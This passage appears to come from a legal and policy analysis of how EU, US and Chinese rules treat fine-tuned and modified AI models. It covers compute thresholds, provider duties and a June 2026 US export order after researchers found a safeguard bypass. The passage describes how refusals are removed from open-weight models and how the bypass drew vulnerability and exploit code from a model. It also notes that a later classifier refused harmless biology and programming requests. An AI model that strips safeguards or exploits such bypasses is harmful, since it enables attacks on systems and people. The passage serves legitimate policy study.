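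The gap probably varies by field. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, so a security firm can learn about an attack even when the attacker controls the model. Someone planning dangerous biology on a private machine has no victim yet and leaves no such traces. As expected, then, the provider of a hosted model reported all five biology cases, and they are weak evidence of how many people use open-weight models for the same purpose.

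The repository counts are incomplete in a similar way. Both teams relied heavily on words like "uncensored" in names and descriptions, so they mostly found models whose makers advertised the missing safeguards. The counts may omit altered models uploaded under innocuous names, and they necessarily omit models that were never uploaded. As removing safeguards gets easier, more people can do it themselves instead of downloading someone else's version, so private use could grow while the public count stays the same.

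## How EU and US safety statutes classify a modified model

These counts omit anyone who retrains a model on a private machine and tells nobody. Whether that person has duties under AI safety law depends on how the law classifies the modified model. EU and US lawmakers have chosen different tests, most of which measure the amount of computation used.

### What the EU Act leaves open

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A recital in the Act's explanatory, non-binding preamble adds that people can modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". The Act does not specify when a modified model counts as new, or when the person who modified it becomes its provider.

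The European Commission, which alone enforces the Act's rules on models, published its test for modified models in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It was still giving the same test in April 2026 in its published answers to common questions. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

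The guidelines sort models mainly by training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has to document it, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider also has to test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A free and open-source licence removes some of the documentation duties, but not for systemic-risk models.

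Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above a threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and was unsure whether another 126, more than a third of the candidates, were above it too.

The Act's rules on models apply only to providers. According to the European Commission, an employer who gives staff access to a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the model complies. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is the model's provider. Hosts and users can therefore obey this part of the Act without knowing a model's status, but this also means it gives them no reason to find out.

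### New versions from the same provider

The Commission treats a model as the same model after its large pre-training run, whatever the original provider later does to it. This covers further training, compression and a new product name. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes this explicit and applies the compute test for new models only to changes made by others.

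A provider therefore keeps its duties when it releases a new version, and it must add the compute used for further training to the model's total. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 1.2 × 10^24 on further training, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

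Under this broad idea of a model, customers also cannot see whether a release legally counts as a new model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline can still apply to a version released in late 2026 if it descends from an older pre-training run. The European Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the provider has not published.

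When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the European Commission would assess case by case whether the customer or the provider made the change, and it considers control over the weights an important factor. A customer who uploads training examples through OpenAI's service never holds the weights, so the fine-tuned model may legally be OpenAI's own version.

### When the duties begin

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model should not be in the systemic-risk category, for example by showing that its abilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds, because they manage a risk that the model still presents, but a provider may succeed if the model would pose no systemic risk even without them. In effect, the EU counts abilities that safeguards block, so removing the refusals from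 a systemic-risk model does not change its status.

"Most advanced" is a moving standard because the Commission compares a model with others at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of ability. Hacker and Holweg argue for a fixed level in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They point out that under a moving standard, GPT-4 could have left the category when OpenAI released GPT-4o, although GPT-4 had become no safer and older models tend to receive less maintenance. The guidelines partly avoid this result because a model above the compute threshold loses its status when the Commission accepts its provider's arguments. An overtaken model therefore does not seem to lose it automatically.

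Suppose that training takes a model past 10^25 operations on 1 March, and its provider tells nobody. In November, the Commission finds out and designates it as a systemic-risk model. The provider's duties date from March, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify. Submitting arguments against the classification would not have suspended those duties.

A second model used only 5 × 10^24 operations, but in November the Commission concludes that its abilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The duties for this model begin on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider cannot be unaware of this second kind of status, because it does not exist until the Commission announces it.

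The second route could in principle cover a model that became dangerous through added tools. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. But the Commission, or the panel of scientists that can alert it, first has to learn about the model.

So a hidden status does bind the provider in the first case, but enforcement is a separate problem. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach may work well with a few large, well-known developers, but it offers little against an anonymous account that uploads an altered model.

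### A third of the original compute

Under the Commission's test, a downstream modifier in principle becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens, a large collection for a private person, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

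If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of the legal cutoff for that type of model. The cutoff is 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The table applies each threshold to the model with 70 billion weights.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold (operations) | Training tokens needed to reach it | Threshold compared with fine-tuning on 100 million tokens |
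|---|---|---|---|
| The original compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 50,000 times as high |
| Only that the original is not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | about 800 times as high |
| Only that the original is a systemic-risk model (a mistake here) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | about 79,000 times as high |

The modifier has to know whether the original model is classed as systemic-risk to choose between the two fallback thresholds, which differ by a factor of a hundred. That classification depends largely on the original's training compute, which the modifier doesn't know. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a model whose provider never notified the Commission would be missing from it.

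The fallback also means that two identical modified models could be classified differently, depending on what the modifier could find out about the original model's training compute. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the model on 240 billion tokens, which takes about 10^23 operations. If the developer has published the original compute, this is far below the threshold, but if the developer has kept it secret and the modifier can't estimate it, this is three times the fallback threshold and he may be a provider.

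Modifiers can often estimate training compute, and the Commission accepts calculations based on a model's architecture or on the hardware used. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and training used 40% of that capacity, the total was about 3 × 10^24 operations, which puts the threshold for a modifier at about 10^24. At the same efficiency and $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would cost about $1.4 million. In its own tests, OpenAI imagined an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could exceed the threshold, though nothing suggests that they would need to use that much compute.

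The lower-compute attacks described earlier fall far below the compute threshold. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models trained 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. Even the lowest fallback threshold is about 2,700 times higher.

The Commission knows that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large and small models differently. It also expects modifications that meet the threshold to change the model in ways that matter to regulators and that the original provider could not have foreseen.

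The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a regulator could argue that a much smaller change had significantly raised a model's systemic risk. In its summary for companies, however, the European Commission states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service can reasonably rely on that statement. It seems a modifier with worse intentions can too, until the Commission or a court applies the broader systemic-risk test.

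### A modifier who does cross the line

Someone who modifies a model using enough compute becomes a provider only if they also place it on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A company's internal use can count as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Someone who retrains a model and keeps it on a home server for private use is probably not a provider, however much compute they used.

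If the original was a systemic-risk model and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for systemic-risk models, even if nobody has shown that the new model is as capable as the original. Some of the paperwork is lighter because it only has to cover the modifier's changes and the added data.

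This inheritance applies to very few people. Any model above 10^25 operations has a modification threshold above 3.3 × 10^24, which is more than the estimated compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. Someone who modifies such a model with less compute than the threshold inherits nothing.

### Changes that fall below it

A low threshold for regulating modifiers would make thousands of people repeat similar tests. One could argue that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should be responsible for small changes instead, since it has to assess the model's risks throughout its life. Anyone releasing weights can foresee that people will remove the model's refusals, because doing so is cheap and common. One laboratory can test the model with its refusals removed before release, as OpenAI did. Hacker and Holweg defend duties on the original developer on similar economic grounds, arguing that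 one developer can usually prevent a problem more cheaply than a thousand firms that build on its model.

The argument depends on the original provider having safety duties. Training the model with 70 billion weights took fewer than 10^25 operations, so neither its developer nor the person who fine-tunes it normally has to assess systemic risk. The same is true of most small models. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took only 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and many of the uncensored models that Garcia and colleagues counted were no larger.

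The draft guidelines of April 2025 contained a second test, described by Hacker and Holweg, under which a modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original compute and the modifier's compute together crossed 10^25 operations for the first time. Suppose someone adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The draft test would have covered this modifier because the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The final guidelines' rules on modifiers omit that test, and they do not cover this modifier because the addition is only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the draft test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the 10^25 threshold by dividing a model's development among themselves. The final text still covers a contractor who works on the original provider's behalf, but not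 an independent firm that continues another firm's work.

Distillation can also give a model abilities that its compute count doesn't reflect. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion weights writes 10 billion tokens of answers. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes 2 × 10^21 operations. Training a model with 8 billion weights on those answers takes another 4.8 × 10^20. The total is about 2.5 × 10^21, a fortieth of the threshold for general-purpose models, even if the teacher was far above the systemic-risk threshold. If the smaller model started from existing weights, its earlier training would matter too, but the teacher's training still would not. Hacker and Holweg would presume that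 a distilled model has inherited its teacher's generality and abilities unless someone shows otherwise.

Specialising a model can take it out of the category, because a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations. Hacker and Holweg point out that a company could avoid the duties by narrowing a model. They also object that the draft guidelines treat models that only write code as narrow, because code runs hospitals, banks and weapons. The final guidelines drop coding from the examples of narrow models and count code as a form of text. Models of genetic sequences are more clearly excluded. Evo 2 would normally fall outside the criterion because it generates sequences rather than language, although its possible misuse involves viruses.

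Developers can try to fill some of these gaps by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a licence could restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed, make the modifier pay any resulting fines, and state that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider. Orrick warns that an open-source developer could lose its exemption by adding such terms, because the exemption depends on people being free to modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does allow proportionate terms against especially dangerous uses. A contract is also of little use against a modifier whom the developer can't identify.

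### Article 25 and changes of purpose

The EU Act regulates AI systems separately from models, and classifies them more by purpose than by compute. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control. Article 25 extends a provider's duties to anyone other than the original provider who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk.

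The third case requires no technical change. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result.

The intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 in which the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. Two companies selling identical software could then have different duties because only one excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. A customer who ignored the exclusion could become the provider under Article 25.

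A regulator can read instructions and advertisements, so this status is easier to check than training compute, but a regulator can less easily see how customers use the product. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

Article 25 does little about biological and computer security hazards. The Act's high-risk list names sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, but connecting a model to hacking tools to break into a company is not on it. Criminal law covers the break-in, but the break-in does not make the software high-risk under the Act.

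The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown reports that the ban covers selling a system for this purpose, selling one without reasonable measures to prevent it, and using one to make such images. The ban applies to a person who fine-tunes an image model to produce this material, even if the training took very little compute. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

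Hacker and Holweg would extend Article 25 to models by analogy. A firm that renamed someone else's model after itself, as "PromptCompany-GPT", would become its provider because it would be vouching for the model with its reputation. A firm that used a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. The Commission has not adopted the idea in its rules on modifiers. The proposal would impose a provider's duties on firms that brand a model honestly, but not on an anonymous uploader who invents a name.

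### The American definitions

American lawmakers have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that figure in 2023 for its reporting requirements. The same figure appears in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also used it initially.

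| Text | Does a stranger's small fine-tuning count? | Who has duties because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | Yes, in advance, if the original was easy to make dangerous | The original developer, if the model was above the reporting line |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, as a "covered model derivative" | The original developer |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | Nobody |
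| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | No | Nobody |

The executive order had the broadest definition. It covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. Models with safeguards were still covered. An official could therefore classify the original model before release without having to observe a later change.

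The weak point was that the order did not define "easily". Qi and colleagues removed a model's refusals for less than $0.20, and it would be hard to deny that this was easy. If a model became dangerous only when modified by someone as well equipped as the attacker in OpenAI's test, its developer could argue that it was not easy to modify, and an official could reply that many organisations have such resources.

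The order's reporting duties covered fewer models than its definition did. Until officials set other criteria, the duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A third party with a small fine-tuned model therefore had nothing to report. However, the lower threshold for biological data applied to models of a kind that the EU criterion leaves out.

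SB 1047 dealt most explicitly with changes made by others. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. A smaller change would have produced only a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would therefore have been responsible for every modified version of a covered model, but the developer of an open-weight model would have been responsible for changes it could neither see nor stop. Supporters of open release strongly opposed this.

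SB 53 dropped that duty. It defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, counting compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is someone who has used that much compute to train such a model, or intends to. Suppose a company takes a released model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26, may be a frontier model, but the company used only a fifth of the required compute itself and is probably not a frontier developer. There could then be a frontier model for which nobody has a frontier developer's duties. A frontier developer that deploys a substantially modified version of its own model has to publish a new transparency report.

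The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This tied the model's status to its ancestry in a way that the EU's method of counting does not. But the duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a small firm could have distilled one without taking on those duties. Amendments agreed when Governor Hochul signed the Act brought it closer to SB 53 and tied its main duties to revenue above $500 million, but neither version covers an individual working on a rented chip.

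### The dispute over compute thresholds

The Commission defends training compute as the most suitable measure for now, while admitting that it is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a provider can estimate before training starts. For a small company, estimating compute is much easier than proving what a model can or cannot do.

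Newsom argued the opposite in his veto message on SB 1047. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept the same compute threshold but mainly requires transparency from developers.

Hacker and Holweg accept compute thresholds as a starting point. They reply to critics that the alternatives, such as test scores or the number of weights, are also crude. Test scores have serious problems, since a result can depend heavily on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's did. A legislator can also make a crude threshold more flexible. The EU lets providers contest the presumption, and it lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, change the threshold or add other measures.

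These corrections suit original models better than modified ones. The Commission could examine a few dozen major releases one by one, but hardly the thousands of repositories that Garcia and colleagues counted. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. A threshold low enough to cover a model fine-tuned on 100 million tokens of toxicology papers would also cover the same model fine-tuned on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, because both take the same amount of compute.

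Small changes can also have large unintended effects. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning on narrow material changes a model's behaviour well beyond that material. Compute thresholds also miss changes that involve no training, such as giving a model access to a document collection.

One alternative would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed that its risks had not changed. Hacker and Holweg consider this faithful to the Act's aims but too heavy a burden for many firms. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a "consequence scan" for changes below it. The modifier would list what could go wrong and use an engineering method to rank each failure by how severe, likely and hard to detect it is. If the scan showed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider even though the change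 used little compute.

Under this test, the material added to a model matters more than the technique used to add it. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be a minor change, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could make the firm a provider. Hacker and Holweg would reserve provider status for catastrophic risks. If workers were hurt because a factory's maintenance assistant relied on outdated manuals, Hacker and Holweg would leave the matter to ordinary liability law.

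The scan would cover many of the dangerous changes that the Commission's indicator misses. Sun and colleagues' objection to the word "substantial" also applies to "major". A bigger problem is that whoever modifies the model also runs the scan. A careful firm would run it and might take on new duties as a result. Someone training a model to help with a pathogen would already know what the scan would find and keep it to himself. The rule would still give a regulator who discovered the model clearer grounds to act against him, because the regulator would not first have to show that he had used a third of the original compute.

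## Export controls and the June 2026 order

Safety statutes mostly place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Export controls restrict who may receive a product, and officials can apply them to products that are not on any list. In June 2026, the US government applied them to two hosted Anthropic models three days after their release.

### Lists and catch-all rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department its main power over dual-use exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items by technical features, such as the precision of a machine tool. An exporter compares a product with the list and checks whether it needs a licence for the destination.

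Catch-all rules also cover products that are not on the list, depending on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with them. A company selling ordinary pumps needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use them to make chemical weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. But if the buyer convincingly deceives the seller, the seller lacks this knowledge and has no duty under the rule. The EU's compute presumption, by contrast, binds a provider whether or not anyone else can see that its model exceeds the threshold.

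BIS can settle the question by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The letter binds only the company that receives it, not a competitor selling the same product.

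An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Brazil.

### Published weights

The regulations exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so a developer who posts a model's weights on a public website generally puts them outside the controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

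In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, not models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any list entry for weights in June 2026.

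For most derivatives, the compute threshold would have mattered more than the exclusion for published weights. A fine-tuned version of a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations stays far below the threshold of 10^26, whether or not it is published. A private derivative of an open model above the threshold is a harder case, because the original weights are public but the changed weights are not.

Under the catch-all rules, the exclusion may let someone publish a model that they would need a licence to send privately. Suppose a man in Ohio fine-tunes an open-weight model to attack computer networks and sends the file to someone he knows works for Chinese military intelligence. If weights count as technology under the regulations, he probably needs a licence. If he posts the file on a public website instead, the exclusion seems to apply, even though the same person can download it. A separate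 rule against Americans supporting foreign military intelligence might still cover him, because it applies to his conduct regardless of the file's status.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block hazardous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners for defending computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government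 had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials, according to an Axios account cited by the law firm Steptoe.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

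Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans in the United States therefore lost access too, although the order did not restrict their use.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The government has disclosed little about its reasons. In the letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what these users would do with the models, or why this risk required a licence for a user in Canada. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

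Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that it understood the reason to be a bypass of Fable's safeguards. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the results. If the results are right, attackers without Fable could still use other models to do almost everything Amazon had demonstrated.

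The company also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can prevent every bypass, so withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with the government and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

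Anthropic's tests show that this bypass revealed little, but they do not rule out that another could reveal more. The company expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" bypass, which unlocks a whole class of hazardous behaviour. The government could reasonably worry about that, although a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one will soon be found.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

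Anthropic's foreign customers used its models remotely and never received the weights. BIS had previously treated such use as outside export control. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

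The department could argue that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this argument weak, because the rule on deemed exports excludes finished programs even though someone can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from them. The essay also discusses legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's order covered the models, regardless of what they answered.

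Regulating a model's answers would be difficult, according to a separate analysis in Just Security. Export rules assume that a known sender transfers fixed information to a known recipient, but a model can produce unlimited new information for people the provider may not know.

Lutnick's letter relied on the rule about military intelligence and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The military intelligence rule applies to listed countries, so it fits a worldwide restriction poorly. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim power before. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

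### What the model could do, and who was using it

The order named Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic could tell at once which models it covered. Two other facts were much harder to establish.

One issue was what Fable could do when a safeguard failed. Anthropic sorts bypasses by whether they unlock nearly harmless behaviour, one harmful task or a whole class of harmful tasks, and it places the Amazon finding in the first group. Without any safeguards, however, Fable would be roughly as capable as Mythos, because both use the same underlying model. The government never said whether it was judging Fable by all the abilities its safeguards block or only by those a bypass could unlock.

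The other was who was using the model. An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, though the user can disguise it. The address cannot distinguish an American in Boston from a French colleague in the same office. A company can check passports, but it would have to check every user of a product that reached hundreds of millions of people. The checks also would not stop someone from reselling access, as the go-between platform in Anthropic's biology case did.

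The way the restrictions ended shows how much the second fact mattered. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Mythos 5 thus came back before the model with more safeguards, because the government knew which organisations would use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

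### The conditions of return

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The public account of what Anthropic agreed to comes mostly from the company.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses. Under the proposal, severity would depend on how much a bypass adds to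 existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that some users complained about refusals of basic biology questions. The government had accepted a better safeguard as a reason to lift the controls, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category.

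### The same order for a model anyone can download

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, anyone could have run the model without the classifiers and tried to train away its remaining refusals. The public version would soon have been close to Mythos.

On 12 June, Anthropic could have removed the file from its website and refused new downloads, but it could not have disabled existing copies or learned the nationality of the people who had them. It would also have had a strong argument that the order no longer applied, because of the published-weights exclusion. The 26 June exemption for trusted organisations would have been pointless, because anyone with a copy could already use the model. Anthropic could have offered the new classifier as an update, but an attacker would have had no reason to install it.

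Khawam (2026) reaches a similar general conclusion in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, places where a few companies control something that many others need.

The clearest chokepoint is the developer before publication. A letter sent on 8 June would have reached the developer while it still held every copy, although a ban on publishing could face a constitutional challenge. Cloud companies that rent out machines for the largest models are a weaker chokepoint. If BIS could treat remote access as an export, it might order an American cloud company to deny foreign customers access to a particular open-weight model. But the cloud company would have to recognise the model even if a customer had renamed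 or fine-tuned it, and the customer could rent machines in another country instead.

An American order also does not bind a foreign developer that releases its own model. The day after Anthropic shut down Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised it as a model that any business in any country could download and run. The release gave foreign companies an alternative that the US government could not shut down, though GLM-5.2 may not have matched Fable.

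### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

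According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of certain AI technologies that generate malicious code, change it to avoid detection and can attack those systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it met specified benchmarks, because defenders use it too. Developers would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that met any of the first three criteria in the table. A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose disclosure could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

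| Criterion in the draft | Can someone with only the weights check it? | Effect of a small fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | No, only estimate it | Almost none |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Yes, by counting them | None |
| Among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export | Not without comparing it with other models | May raise or lower its rank |
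| Training on "important data" | Usually not | Can bring the model into the category if the new data qualifies |

The first two criteria give very different results. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations, while four had more than 2 trillion weights. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. A model with 2.4 trillion weights that uses 95 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.7 × 10^25 operations. It would exceed the size limit but use about a sixth of the compute limit.

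A limit on the number of weights is unusually easy for a regulator to apply, and a fine-tuned copy normally has the same number as the original. But developers can design a model to stay just under the limit, or distil its abilities into a much smaller one. The ranking criterion is less predictable. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and includes measures as varied as safety, training efficiency and worldwide use. A model could gain or lose its status without any change to its weights, for example if a competitor released something better.

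*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that under the rule on important data, a company might need a licence to send a model abroad even if the training data stayed in China. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several other conditions. A foreign customer could not determine that percentage from the weights file and would have to rely on the developer's records.

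China's draft also differs from Lutnick's order on hosted models. Under the draft, a foreigner could use a restricted model through an app or over the internet without triggering the controls, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. Lutnick's order restricted remote use as well as transfer.

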